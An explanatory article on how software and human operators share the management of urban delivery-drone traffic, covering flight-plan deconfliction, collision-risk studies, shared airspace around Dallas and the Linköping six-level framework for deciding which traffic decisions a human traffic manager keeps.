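# Human operators in automated urban drone traffic management

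## Drone traffic over cities and the people who manage it

Urban drone traffic management is the planning, authorisation and monitoring of flights by small uncrewed aircraft over a city. Software does most of this work. These largely automated services are usually called unmanned aircraft system traffic management (UTM), or U-space in Europe. NASA researcher Parimal Kopardekar began work on the idea in 2013. Kopardekar's *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations* describes a system for drones of 55 pounds or less that fly at or below 400 feet, under most other air traffic. Such a system is necessary because some drones fly beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS) of the person responsible for them.

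In an automated drone traffic system, people still decide what the traffic as a whole may do, and they intervene when an event requires a person. Their work differs from that of an air traffic controller who guides an airliner to a runway.

### From order to landing

Amazon customers in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, can choose drone delivery at checkout if their address is in range and the item, such as a phone charger, weighs five pounds or less and fits in a large shoebox. The area around each Amazon drone site is about 175 square miles, equal to a circle with a 7.5-mile radius, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026).

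While workers pack the parcel, the drone company's software draws up a flight plan and sends it to a service supplier, an organisation that provides UTM services to drone operators. A large drone company may act as its own supplier, while someone who photographs houses for estate agents would more likely subscribe to one. The supplier's software checks the plan against other operators' plans and any closed areas, and a plan that conflicts has to change before take-off. Other firms supply weather, terrain and 3D map data.

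The drone then takes off and flies the route by itself, while the supplier's software checks that it keeps to the plan. If an aircraft appears that was not in any plan, the last resort is detect and avoid, in which the drone or its operator senses other aircraft and keeps clear of them. The drone delivers the parcel at the address and flies home. Most Amazon drone orders arrive about an hour after checkout, and the flight can be a very small part of the wait. Zipline (2026), a rival company, reported an average flight time of three minutes for April.

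Nobody steered the drone, but a fleet supervisor at the drone company was responsible for it and for many others in flight at the same time. The industry often still calls this person the pilot in command, a title from when each aircraft had its own pilot.

Two other roles are easy to confuse with the fleet supervisor's. The tower controller works at an airport, is responsible for crewed aircraft on and near its runways and taxiways, and deals with delivery drones only where their routes come close to those aircraft. The traffic manager oversees all drone traffic over an area, regardless of who flies the drones. A fleet supervisor in Dallas is responsible for only one company's drones, while a traffic manager for the city would have authority over competing companies' drones as well but would not fly any of them.

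The regulator has authority over all of them and decides who may fly and under what conditions. In the United States, this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg et al., 2021) adds other stakeholders: police and ambulance services that want priority, shops and restaurants that have promised a delivery time, local governments, and the residents below.

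### Why controllers cannot clear every drone

Conventional air traffic control divides the sky into blocks called sectors and puts one to three controllers in charge of each. As Kopardekar describes the job, a controller accepts each aircraft from the neighbouring sector, makes sure its pilot is on the right radio frequency, looks for pairs of aircraft that will come too close, moves one of them, and hands each aircraft on at the far boundary. On the long stretches between airports, "too close" means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

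A pilot flying under instrument rules, the rules for cloud and poor visibility, must ask the sector's controllers before turning, climbing, descending or changing speed. Only the controllers know the position of every aircraft and every constraint on the airspace, such as a storm, a VIP flight or a search and rescue mission, so only they can judge whether a change is safe.

Manual control works well up to the number of aircraft that a person can keep track of. Lundberg and colleagues put this limit at about 7 to 15 aircraft at a time in a sector. That is compatible with the American alert threshold of 18 aircraft, plus or minus 3, for a sector between airports, because such a sector may have up to three controllers.

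If the limit applied to drones, a city with 300 in the air at once would need 20 controllers at 15 drones per controller, or 43 at 7 per controller.

Even 43 controllers would probably be too few, because the calculation treats drones like airliners. Airliners cross a controller's screen slowly because the distances are long. Drones over a city would cross it quickly, and Lundberg and colleagues expect many possible conflicts within a short period. Twenty controllers would also mean dividing the city into twenty small sectors, and a drone crossing town would be handed over several times. If each flight lasts three minutes, a controller with 15 drones on the screen takes on a new one every 12 seconds and lets one go just as often. Doubling the flight time to include the trip home only increases the interval to 24 seconds. Hiring more controllers would not solve this, because smaller sectors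 mean more handovers per flight.

The number of aircraft is a crude measure of a controller's workload (the mental and physical demand of the task). Eighteen aircraft in line on one route are easier to manage than a smaller number that converge while climbing and descending. In the largest such study that Kopardekar reports, his team replayed half-hour samples of real traffic and collected 6,480 data points from controllers and supervisors. They then compared the aircraft count with a model that used 52 variables, including the number of climbing aircraft and the difficulty of spotting aircraft that converge at shallow angles. At best, the model accounted for 84% of the variation in workload and the count for 63%. At worst, the figures were 32% and 13%. The figure of 15 is therefore only a rough guide. Delivery drones also have many of the features that make traffic hard to manage, because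 every flight consists of a climb, a short, fast trip and a descent, and the routes from rival depots cross.

When there are few drones, each can have its own altitude or block of air, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, and hardly anyone needs to watch for conflicts. Conflicts become a concern when there are too many drones to separate this way and they have to share airspace.

### From permission to exception

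Kopardekar calls the conventional arrangement management by permission. A pilot who wants to climb out of turbulence must ask the controller and wait for approval. UTM uses management by exception, in which the authority tells operators where they must not go and what they must not do, and leaves the rest to them. If a warehouse fire makes a square mile of sky unsafe, the authority announces the closure once, and every company's software plans around it without anyone having to clear each drone individually.

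In the simulator that Lundberg and colleagues built, each delivery service has to agree a flight plan with the control authority before take-off. If the traffic manager then moves a geofence, a digital boundary that drones must stay inside or outside, the services have to renegotiate the plans of drones already in the air. Flights still need approval, but software gives it, and no person considers each request.

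For this to be safe, operators need the knowledge that controllers used to have. That requirement explains most of UTM's architecture. Suppliers share their customers' intended flights digitally through standard interfaces, so that each can see the traffic its own customers will meet. Kopardekar describes the system, which has no central control room, as federated, with many operators and suppliers inside a common framework, while the regulator keeps the power to approve operations and the air navigation authority announces the constraints. U-space, in the 2023 edition of its concept of operations, relies on third-party suppliers in the same way.

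NASA tested the American drone traffic management system in four stages, beginning in remote, low-risk places and ending in 2019 with flights in two cities, Reno and Corpus Christi. Operators found the system useful for knowing what others were doing and for keeping their drones apart. Kopardekar's photograph from Reno shows four small drones. The tests gave good evidence that the parts of the system work together over a populated area, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle hundreds of drones.

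When software handles the individual flights, the human work splits into two parts. One is overarching control, which means deciding the goals, limits, priorities and airspace structure for the traffic as a whole. In November 2026, for example, the delivery company Meituan suspended its drone deliveries in Shenzhen for ten days at the request of regulators, who were preparing for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Asharq Al-Awsat's report *China moves food delivery to the sky* (2026, in Arabic) adds that Meituan's routes in other cities continued as normal. The decision applied to the service across the whole city, regardless of where individual drones were.

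Situational control means stepping into a particular event. Lundberg and colleagues presented a group of air traffic controllers with the case of an ambulance helicopter coming in low towards a hospital, across the drone routes. The controllers wondered what would happen if it landed somewhere else, and whether a person would have time to react at all. They concluded that if there wasn't time, the job would have to go to automation or to someone else.

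### How much traffic there is

Most cities still have very little drone traffic, but a few, mostly in Texas, have a lot more than last year. By July 2026 Zipline had made more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries worldwide, a million of them in the previous twelve months, and about 70% of its flights were in the United States. Wing, another large operator, had made "well over one million" by June, according to a company statement in sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026). Amazon was making thousands of deliveries a day from 11 American sites in August and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, about six times its coverage at the time.

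Walmart (2026) announced its millionth drone delivery in May, and 40% of those deliveries came in a single quarter. That quarter averaged roughly 4,500 a day from 66 stores, or about 70 per store. Because Wing and Zipline fly for Walmart, adding its total to theirs would count some deliveries twice.

Crowding depends on how many drones are in the air at once, which can be roughly estimated from daily deliveries in Dallas-Fort Worth. Logistics Update Africa's *Drone delivery firm Zipline hits $21.5bn valuation* reported in November that Zipline had made more than a million deliveries there in 2026. That is about 3,000 a day. If each drone flies three minutes out and three minutes back, and deliveries run twelve hours a day, about 25 Zipline drones are in the air at a typical moment across the entire metropolitan region. Lunch and dinner must be busier, but Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets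 Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* still seems right to call today's operations "relatively low-density".

In August 2026, however, Zipline and Uber announced that they intend to make one million deliveries a day by 2029. Under the same assumptions, their partnership alone would have more than 8,000 drones in the air at once across the country. Kopardekar puts the peak for conventional aircraft at about 7,000.

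Police and fire services add flights that are harder to plan for. A drone following a suspect's car, for example, cannot file its route in advance. Police1's *Preparing public safety for the next era of shared airspace* reports that over six years the FAA approved about 50 programmes for sending a drone ahead of first responders, then approved more than 1,000 in six months after it simplified the process in 2025. In a North Texas exercise that NASA described in April 2026, commercial drones moved aside when a police, fire or rescue drone launched, but the tools being tested were still in development.

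### Which of these jobs exist

Tower controllers and regulators long predate drones, but the fleet supervisor's job is new. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review profiled the remote pilots who oversee delivery fleets over Dallas. Newsroom America's summary of the piece describes this as a fast-growing occupation that requires FAA credentials. Service suppliers also operate, on a modest scale. Flytrex, a delivery company in Dallas, shares airspace with competitors through an automated UTM service, and sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026) reports nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, or a little over 300 a day. Much of the rest of UTM, including its governance and many technical standards, remains unsettled.

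Lundberg and colleagues describe the traffic manager's job through Sam, a hypothetical air traffic controller who places geofences and other traffic structures over a city and adjusts them during the day. They developed Sam's work using a scenario, a simulator and two workshops, with four and five participants. Their evidence therefore comes from people who had never done the job, most of whom had a background in air traffic control and were trained to clear aircraft one at a time.

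## How software keeps drones apart

Software can keep drones apart at three stages. Strategic deconfliction removes conflicts between planned flights before take-off. Tactical deconfliction changes routes or speeds in flight to prevent a conflict. Detect and avoid handles any remaining conflicts. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance*, a report on NASA's flight tests, traces this order to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation. American delivery companies now use strategic deconfliction with each other every day, while tactical deconfliction between companies is still mostly in development.

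### Filing a flight

The drone operator's software uses the delivery address, the weather and what the drone can do to plan the flight as a chain of boxes in the air. Each box has sides, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. Engineers call the chain an operational intent. For a roof inspection, the software might instead reserve a single box around the building for 20 minutes.

American suppliers follow a standard from ASTM International, a standards organisation. It requires a drone to be inside its boxes for at least 95% of its flight time, so a six-minute flight could spend 18 seconds outside them and still comply. In *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard has no other requirement for how operators draw the boxes. A gust can push a drone out of boxes that are too small, while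 boxes that are too big block air that nobody is using.

Human judgement comes in before anyone orders a delivery, when engineers decide how much room to allow for wind and navigation errors.

### Comparing plans

The operator's service supplier then checks whether the boxes overlap with anyone else's in both space and time. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) describes how this works without a central computer that approves flights. Suppliers share a directory, the Discovery and Synchronization Service, which shows them the other flights planned nearby. If no boxes overlap, the supplier submits the plan with version codes that prove it used the latest information. If another supplier has changed a nearby plan in the meantime, the codes are out of date and the check starts again.

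The directory works on a first-come, first-served basis, so the flight submitted later usually has to change. Its operator's software can choose another route, height or time. In some cases, NASA's concept also let operators negotiate to share the airspace where their plans overlapped.

Suppose two delivery drones from rival depots need to cross the same block of air above a road junction, and flight A filed first.

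| Plan | Time reserved in the block | Height | Overlap with flight A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 12:04:00 to 12:05:00 | 200–250 feet | |
| Flight B as first planned | 12:04:35 to 12:05:35 | 200–250 feet | 25 seconds |
| Flight B, 40 seconds later | 12:05:15 to 12:06:15 | 200–250 feet | None (15-second gap) |
| Flight B, 80 feet higher | 12:04:35 to 12:05:35 | 280–330 feet | None (30-foot gap) |

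The 25-second overlap does not mean that the drones would have collided. At 60 miles per hour, a drone crosses a 500-foot block in about six seconds, and the rest of the reserved minute is a margin for arriving early or late.

Delaying flight B is simple, but it moves every later box on the route, so the supplier has to check the whole flight again. The height change keeps the delivery on time, but height is limited. With the same spacing, a third drone would need the air from 360 to 410 feet, which extends past the 400-foot ceiling.

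### How large a gap is enough

The ASTM standard can forbid overlaps, but it does not require a gap. Xue and colleagues modeled the effect of a gap. They assumed that a drone's position follows a bell curve, so the drone is occasionally outside its box. They then multiplied the probability of a collision by the time both boxes are active, so halving that time halves the risk.

When two parallel boxes with no gap between them were active together for 60 seconds, the collision probability was about 1 in 4,800. A 100-foot gap cut it to about 1 in 18 million. For two routes that met at an acute angle, the probability over the same period was about 1 in 310,000 without a gap, and even a 500-foot gap only reduced it to 1 in 1.3 million. A single fixed gap for all flights would therefore waste space in some places and give too little protection in others.

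Assuming one hour of total flight time, the parallel pair with no gap had a risk of 3.5 collisions per million flight hours. That is 35 times the target of one per ten million that the same NASA group used a year later. Software that only checks for overlaps would accept both plans, and nobody would normally review them. Xue and colleagues propose requiring enough distance to meet the safety target. The figures depend on the bell curve, which operators would need to check against records of where their drones actually flew.

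### Shared airspace near Dallas

The FAA added drone-to-drone collisions to its safety risk policy in 2023, as commercial drone operations in North Texas began to overlap, according to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*. The agency asked the drone companies for proposals, and they chose strategic deconfliction. The delivery companies Wing and Manna made the first shared flights in June 2024, and a month later the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver in the same airspace. By May 2025, Wing and Flytrex were coordinating their daily deliveries this way, as Business Wire's *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace* announced.

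In January and February 2026, Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries around two suburbs, Little Elm and Wylie, according to a Flytrex statement published by sUAS News. In Wylie, Wing's depot is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The two companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, for more than ten hours a day. Their software exchanged flight plans and adjusted routes without the companies' staff having to contact each other, and Flytrex reported no airspace conflicts.

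This is a good record, but few drones were flying at once. Eight thousand deliveries over 31 days is about 260 a day, or at most 26 an hour across both suburbs. If each flight took six minutes, two or three drones were typically in the air. Flytrex also did not report how many plans the software had to change, which would show how often it prevented a conflict.

In CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations*, Reinaldo Negron, Wing's head of UTM, says there are 100,000 overlapping flights a month nationally. About 15 companies now take part.

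*One year on*, by Butterworth-Hayes, reports that the network had no major safety incidents in its first year. However, while some suppliers were still qualifying to join, faults in their systems stopped the wider network from authorising new flights. Industry participants told Butterworth-Hayes that this was very rare and that they fixed it quickly. Keeping drones on the ground during such a failure is safer than letting them take off without a check, but it means a fault in one company's system can delay its competitors' flights.

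Committees of suppliers write the network's rules, such as how to treat priority flights, and a change to their shared agreement takes 90 days.

The port of Rotterdam introduced a simpler system on 26 November 2026. In much of the port, commercial operators now register the area they want to use through an app or a direct software connection and no longer need clearance from an air traffic controller. Confirmations are first come, first served there too, according to PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance*.

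### Checking flights against their plans

A plan only protects other drones if the aircraft follows it. Conformance monitoring compares a drone's reported position with the boxes in its plan. If the drone leaves them, the software can warn its operator and send other operators an updated plan. The ASTM standard covers these warnings to other operators. However, *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), an American government paper for ICAO, still listed them among the capabilities to be added to the American network.

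Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, worked out when drones need this extra protection. They started from an industry estimate that strategic deconfliction cuts the risk of drone-to-drone collisions by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Planning alone is enough if the share of flights that depart from their plans, q, stays below a limit:

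q ≤ 2 × [1 − (1 − T/R)^(1/(m(m − 1)))]

Here T is the target collision risk, R is the risk without strategic deconfliction, and m is the number of flights per flight hour. If T is one in ten million and R is one in ten thousand, no more than about one flight in 45,000 may depart from its plan when m is 10, and about one in 190,000 when m is 20. Doubling the traffic makes the limit roughly four times as strict, because the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the number of flights. Denser traffic also raises R, which tightens the limit further.

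The result also depends on which risk regulators choose to limit. Xue and colleagues repeated the analysis for injuries on the ground, assuming 10,000 operations an hour for 14 hours a day. Under a limit equivalent to 766 injuries a year, planning alone would suffice in rural, suburban and urban areas. They also tested a limit equivalent to ten injuries a year.

The model makes two generous assumptions. It treats the collision risk between drones that follow valid plans as zero, although the group had earlier calculated that some risk remains even with a gap. It also assumes that the software detects a stray drone and resolves any conflict instantly.

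### When every flight needs a new plan

Jessen, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested how long replanning takes when the network is busy. The simulation covered a metropolitan area with two suppliers and 40 planned flights. A single closure, such as a person might order for a VIP visit, meant that all 40 flights needed new plans. At the same moment, a drone already in the air could no longer keep to its plan, for example because winds were stronger than expected. If it did not get back to an accepted plan within 60 seconds, its operator had to declare a contingency and might have to end the flight early.

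When the 40 new plans arrived within 30 seconds, the conflict checks took up to nearly 30 seconds, excluding the slowest 5%. That is about half of the minute available to the airborne drone, and it doesn't include the time to calculate a route, have the operator accept it and send it to the drone. Jessen then shortened the period in which the 40 requests arrived and found a point at which the drone could no longer get a new plan in time.

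The delays came from the version codes. If both suppliers check nearby plans at once, the first to finish makes the other's version codes out of date, and the other has to start again. The simulation allowed up to five attempts per flight. More requests cause more restarts, which keep the suppliers busy for longer.

Jessen also varied the speed of the suppliers' connections to the directory. At first, the network always rejected one particular flight from the first supplier, but it became more likely to accept that flight as the second supplier's connection got slower. A company could therefore gain access to airspace by moving its servers closer to the directory, and could lose that access if a cyberattack slowed its connection.

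The 30-second figure comes from one scenario, run with the laboratory's own software on a single computer, so it is not a forecast for Dallas. That software only accepted or rejected plans and did not look for new routes. But the restarts are part of the network's design, and faster computers would shorten them without removing them. Jessen concludes that the network needs a way to coordinate simultaneous requests or prioritize some of them. Until it has one, the person who orders a closure could unknowingly leave a drone in the air without a valid plan.

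### Adjusting in flight

Tactical deconfliction uses the drones' current positions to work out a change of speed, height or route. Skypuzzler, a Copenhagen company founded by the former air traffic controller Jesper Skou, is developing a "digital air traffic controller" to do this. DroneLife reports that the system combines planning before departure with changes during flight and uses data that drones already send, so they need no extra hardware. In February 2025, Unifly (2025), a maker of UTM systems, announced that it had connected Skypuzzler's software to its own.

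The software relies on accurate drone positions. If satellite navigation is off by a hundred feet, an instruction that looks safe on the map could send one drone towards another. Skypuzzler has been working on this problem in a project with the European Space Agency (ESA), which says the technical concept was finished and ready for development.

Another approach is to give every drone on a route the same rule for keeping its distance. In *Control Protocol Design and Analysis for Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2020) designed a rule that steers each drone away from its neighbours and the edges of the route while matching a set speed. The authority would choose and broadcast the rule, and nobody would have to review detailed flight plans. The researchers proved that the rule prevents collisions if drones enter the route under the right conditions, but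 tested it only in simulation.

### Wing and Robinson

Companies disagree about how much to rely on planning and how much on adjustment in flight. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported in October 2026 that Wing and Robinson Helicopter differ on "strategic vs. dynamic deconfliction". Wing flies small delivery drones between known points. *Robinson Goes Uncrewed* (Thurber, 2026) reported that Robinson launched a business in March 2026 that includes small drones and uncrewed versions of its R44 and R66 helicopters.

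Wing bases its case for planning on experience. Negron argues that existing drones and UTM services are ready for the commercial scale the industry expects, citing the 100,000 overlapping flights a month. The companies managed these flights without depending on government data services.

Mehrnaz Sabet, who leads a NASA-funded student team at Cornell University, argues that drones should adjust their routes more in flight. She told NASA that drivers follow shared rules and react to the cars around them, without agreeing on routes with every other driver before they leave home. Under her approach, drones would still have filed flight plans but could also change course around each other. This would suit police drones whose routes cannot be filed in advance.

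The record near Dallas supports Wing's position at today's density, but it is weaker evidence for the million deliveries a day that Zipline and Uber want by 2029. Xue and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a strict ban on overlapping plans can support only low-density traffic, because the software keeps flights safe by holding some of them back. Jessen's results also suggest that the planning network could be too slow for a drone that needs a new route in the air. Tactical deconfliction will probably become necessary as traffic grows, but it has much less of a track record. Sabet's team, for example, built a virtual city because it could not fly 100 drones at once.

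More adjustment in flight would not necessarily mean more work for people. Pilots or flight coordinators have usually helped make these changes at first, but CANSO expects most systems to become fully autonomous because people will find it increasingly hard to keep up.

### The last resort

Sharing flight plans doesn't help a drone avoid a helicopter whose pilot never filed a plan with the drone network. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* therefore states that every drone operator needs a way to avoid crewed aircraft, whether or not the operator uses a service supplier. For BVLOS flights, operators can use a detect and avoid system or people on the ground who watch the sky.

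A detect-and-avoid system has to sense other aircraft and work out whether their paths will conflict with the drone's. Aircraft that do not broadcast their position are the hardest to handle, because the drone or its operator has to find them with other sensors. An ASTM standard requires systems to detect and avoid these aircraft too, but ASTM notes that several operators have won FAA approval using other methods.

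The FAA has proposed giving drones the right of way over crewed aircraft, with exceptions such as crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. The pilots' association AOPA objects that electronic signals should not be the only means of keeping aircraft apart. The proposal is part of a wider rule on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The final version was still under review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

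Military Aerospace's *Why can’t large drones just fly with regular air traffic?* explains that a detect and avoid system can help the remote pilot of a large uncrewed aircraft spot traffic and keep clear of it. A fleet supervisor with many drones in the air cannot give each one that much attention, so a delivery drone must be able to avoid traffic by itself.

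## Which decisions people keep: six levels of control

Even when software plans the routes and keeps drones apart, someone has to decide how much noise a neighbourhood should put up with. That decision is very different from whether a particular drone should turn left. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden sort such decisions on a six-level scale called Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control (LACC). Their 2021 study, *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, uses the scale to work out which decisions an imaginary traffic manager, Sam, should keep.

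### The six levels

If residents of a suburb complain about drones delivering parcels late in the evening, each level of the scale covers a different part of the response.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | The city treats the complaints as a noise problem |
| 5. Effects | What do we want to achieve? | Quieter evenings, with parcels still arriving |
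| 4. Values | How much is enough, and what may it cost? | A noise limit at every house after 9 p.m., even if deliveries take two minutes longer |
| 3. Generic plans | What sort of plan would work? | A geofence that keeps drones out of an area at set hours |
| 2. Implementation | How does the plan apply here and now? | The geofence covers these twelve streets tonight, and each flight gets a route around them |
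| 1. Physical action | What does each object do? | A drone turns left at the edge of the geofence |

The top two levels cover why people act, the middle two cover what they do, and the bottom two cover how they do it. Each decision narrows the choices below it. If the city had treated the complaints as a safety problem, it might have required parachutes on the drones, and nobody would have discussed a noise limit.

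Lower-level decisions can also undermine higher-level goals. If a delivery company switches to a louder drone, people just outside the geofence may start to complain, even though Sam has not changed anything.

### Where the scale comes from

In *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and automated systems*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) built the scale from older models. One was Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a technical system from its purpose down to its physical parts, usually on five levels. An engineer can use it to trace how a faulty part affects the system's purpose.

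Rasmussen's hierarchy suits control through structures, such as a geofence that someone puts up and leaves in place. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods had a separate model for continuous control, such as steering a bicycle past another rider while correcting for a slippery road. A traffic manager may need both kinds of control. Lundberg and Johansson noticed that the two models had similar levels, and that theories of situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next) could be divided in much the same way. They merged all three into one model with frames at the top.

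The scale is part of their Joint Control Framework, a method for describing how people and automation share control over time. An analyst first lists the processes under way and who controls them, then works out at which levels people and software interact. The last step is to draw a chart, which the researchers call a Score, as in music. It has six parallel lines, one for each level, with time running from left to right. The analyst marks each thing a person notices, decides or does on the line for its level.

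In a prototype for managing drones over a city, the screen shows congestion as a heat map, and the operator moves a slider to set a limit. The software then lets fewer drones take off. The operator notices, decides and acts entirely at the level of values. Without the heat map, the operator would have to judge congestion from the drones' positions and movements alone.

The prototype also let the operator overrule take-off refusals one drone at a time. Lundberg and Johansson point out that this would return the job to manual control, with a person checking each flight.

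When the framework was published, nobody had yet used it in a complete design project or measured how much work it took to use. In *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024) later used it with people who manage aircraft, ships and trains. This tested whether the framework can describe existing jobs, which is easier than using it to design a new one.

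### How much automation, and of what

Many scales of automation rank only how much of the work a machine does. Thomas Sheridan's well-known scale has ten levels, which Dekker and Woods (1999) print in full in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. European aviation regulators also use a similar scale.

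At Sheridan's level 5, software could suggest that one drone turn left, or that the noise limit for the whole suburb go up, and wait for Sam's approval either way. Both suggestions have the same level on Sheridan's scale, but LACC separates them because the turn is a physical action and the noise limit is a value.

In 2026, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou combined the scales in a grid that plots the amount of automation against the kind of work, and tried it on six digital assistants for aviation. Most of the assistants covered several levels of automation, so a single number would have described them badly. The grid came out of HAIKU, an EU project that is also developing an assistant for people who coordinate air traffic over cities, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

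People can be willing to hand over one task but not another, even when both have the same place on both scales. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, worked with five people trained or experienced in air traffic control. They were happy to let software watch an airliner, sometimes for half an hour, until a direct route opened up that avoided restricted areas. But they wanted to check for conflicts with other aircraft themselves, which takes about ten seconds.

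Both checks belong to implementation, and software could do either one. The researchers suggest that the controllers may have been more cautious about the second because it concerns safety, while the direct route only saves fuel. Another possible explanation is that the controllers trusted one of their existing software tools more than the other. The study had five participants, too few to show which explanation is right.

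### "The Computer in Brussels"

The 2021 Linköping study began with a four-person workshop. Three participants worked in air traffic control, and two of them also managed airports. The fourth worked with incidents and airport equipment and flew drones as a hobby. They placed geofences over a simulated city, watched how the traffic responded and discussed what could go wrong.

The researchers went through the recordings and found 19 problem situations, which they sorted into four themes:

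- regular traffic, such as arriving aircraft, drone taxis and delivery drones
- disturbances, such as noise, bad weather, solar flares and rogue drones
- scheduled events, such as a football match
- unscheduled events, such as a fire or a police operation

The participants kept mentioning "The Computer in Brussels", their name for centralised, automated systems that they had to obey and could not control. Their worry therefore came from their own experience at work. The study defines human autonomy as the "freedom to reason without constraints from authority and preconceptions", and a controller who only carries out the computer's instructions has little of it.

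The researchers then wrote five scenarios, two about managing traffic during the day and three about planning the airspace beforehand. They chose one for the second workshop, which five participants joined by video because of the pandemic. After hearing about Sam's day, the participants discussed what would happen if things went differently.

They liked geofences that could turn on and off on a schedule, but pointed out that crewed aircraft are never exactly on time, so Sam would constantly have to replan. They also asked where a broken drone should crash. Nobody had settled which flights should have priority, or who should decide. Sam could clear the air for an ambulance helicopter, for example, but would have no rule for choosing between a police drone and a drone carrying blood to a hospital.

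The workshops were a good way to find problems that engineers might have missed, but not to measure how common those problems would be. A workshop with residents or delivery companies would probably have found different problems. The researchers rate their simulator as medium fidelity and the scenarios as low fidelity, and they have not tested the design in the field.

### Why Sam cannot steer a drone

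The researchers decided that Sam should not control individual drones, because there would be too many for one person. With 300 in the air on six-minute flights, even a person who only approved take-offs would have 1.2 seconds for each.

Sam works mainly with generic plans and their implementation. She might choose a one-way ring of traffic as the type of plan, then decide its location and altitude. The delivery companies' software does part of the implementation by finding each drone a route that follows Sam's plan. The companies also handle all of the steering.

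The traffic manager has limited influence over the top three levels. In the study's design, she sets acceptable levels of risk, congestion and noise within laws and regulations that other people write. Some of these values are negotiable.

Sam can change the altitude of a whole delivery service, but she cannot give instructions to an individual drone in it. If a drone goes rogue, she can move other traffic out of its way, but the company or the police would have to handle the drone itself. The 2020 prototype gave the operator more direct power over individual flights through drone-by-drone approvals.

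The study also considers the opposite arrangement, in which a person steers and software monitors the results. For instance, the software could warn the person about excessive noise but let them choose the route. This might suit someone who enjoys hands-on flying, but it would not solve the problem of having too many drones for people to steer.

### Does giving up steering make people freer?

The researchers argue that controllers gain autonomy when they no longer steer the drones, because steering every drone would leave them no time or attention to plan ahead or reconsider what kind of situation they face. Without that task, they can think about the traffic as a whole. On this view, Sam is still autonomous if she sets goals, rules and plans, even though she never steers a drone.

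The first half of the argument is convincing, because nobody can plan while making a decision every 1.2 seconds. It is less certain that people would use the free time to plan, and the study did not measure this. It also did not compare people who steered with people who planned. The researchers timed one planning task in the simulator, but they played the scenario themselves.

Research on airline pilots gives the argument some support. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2013) studied what pilots think about when they use automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 18 experienced pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747 simulator while the researchers periodically asked what was on their minds. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?* reported that the pilots had more thoughts about the big picture when they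 used more automation. But their minds were more likely to wander when the flight was going smoothly and the automation required nothing from them.

If the software worked well, Sam would have long periods without tasks. Magnus Bång and Jonas Lundberg, two of the Linköping researchers, warn that an operator without tasks soon loses track of the overall situation (Linköping University, 2021). Relieving operators of steering therefore helps only if they still have enough real planning work.

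Swedish train controllers have a job closer to Sam's. In their comparison of traffic control jobs, Lundberg and colleagues explain that automatic safety systems deal with dangerous situations on the track, so the controllers can concentrate on keeping traffic moving. When trains are late, the controllers try to change the plan well before the drivers reach the affected stretch. This is good evidence that people can give up some low-level control and do useful planning instead.

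The same controllers have functions that set several track switches in a row automatically, but they usually leave them off because the functions interfere with their own sense of timing. Automating low-level work may make planning harder when that work is part of how a person carries out a plan.

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting airliners choose more of their own routes while controllers managed by exception. Dekker and Woods tested this idea with four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. In one exercise, an aircraft's radio failed just after its crew had reported starting a climb, as rush-hour traffic was approaching.

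One controller suggested taking control of all incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would be a "mad scramble". Controlling only the first few could leave them in conflict with aircraft coming up behind. A general warning would not help much, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group did not agree on any of these options, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

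The exercise had no hard time limit, so lack of time cannot explain the result. The controllers did not know enough about what each aircraft would do, and most of the available interventions risked creating new problems. Sam would have an advantage, since delivery drones have authorised plans and their software can work out new ones. Her job would be more like the 1990s version if many drones left their plans at once.

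In another of the exercises, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to tell each one where to go. This finding supports the Linköping design, because a geofence works the same way.

A more basic problem is that the argument for giving up steering could also justify giving up almost everything else. Placing geofences takes time too, so software could do that and leave Sam to set the noise limits, and then software could set those as well. The researchers see this danger and ask whether the computer in Brussels could do each task too. If engineers kept answering yes, Sam would end up in the position that the controllers in the first workshop felt they were already in.

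Free time also doesn't give Sam any authority. She becomes more autonomous only if she may use the time to change something important, but the design leaves many goals to regulators and local government. Her freedom can reduce other people's, for example when she closes the airspace above one company's depot to its competitors, who then have to fly around it. The researchers conclude that the design of such systems is "inherently a question of power".

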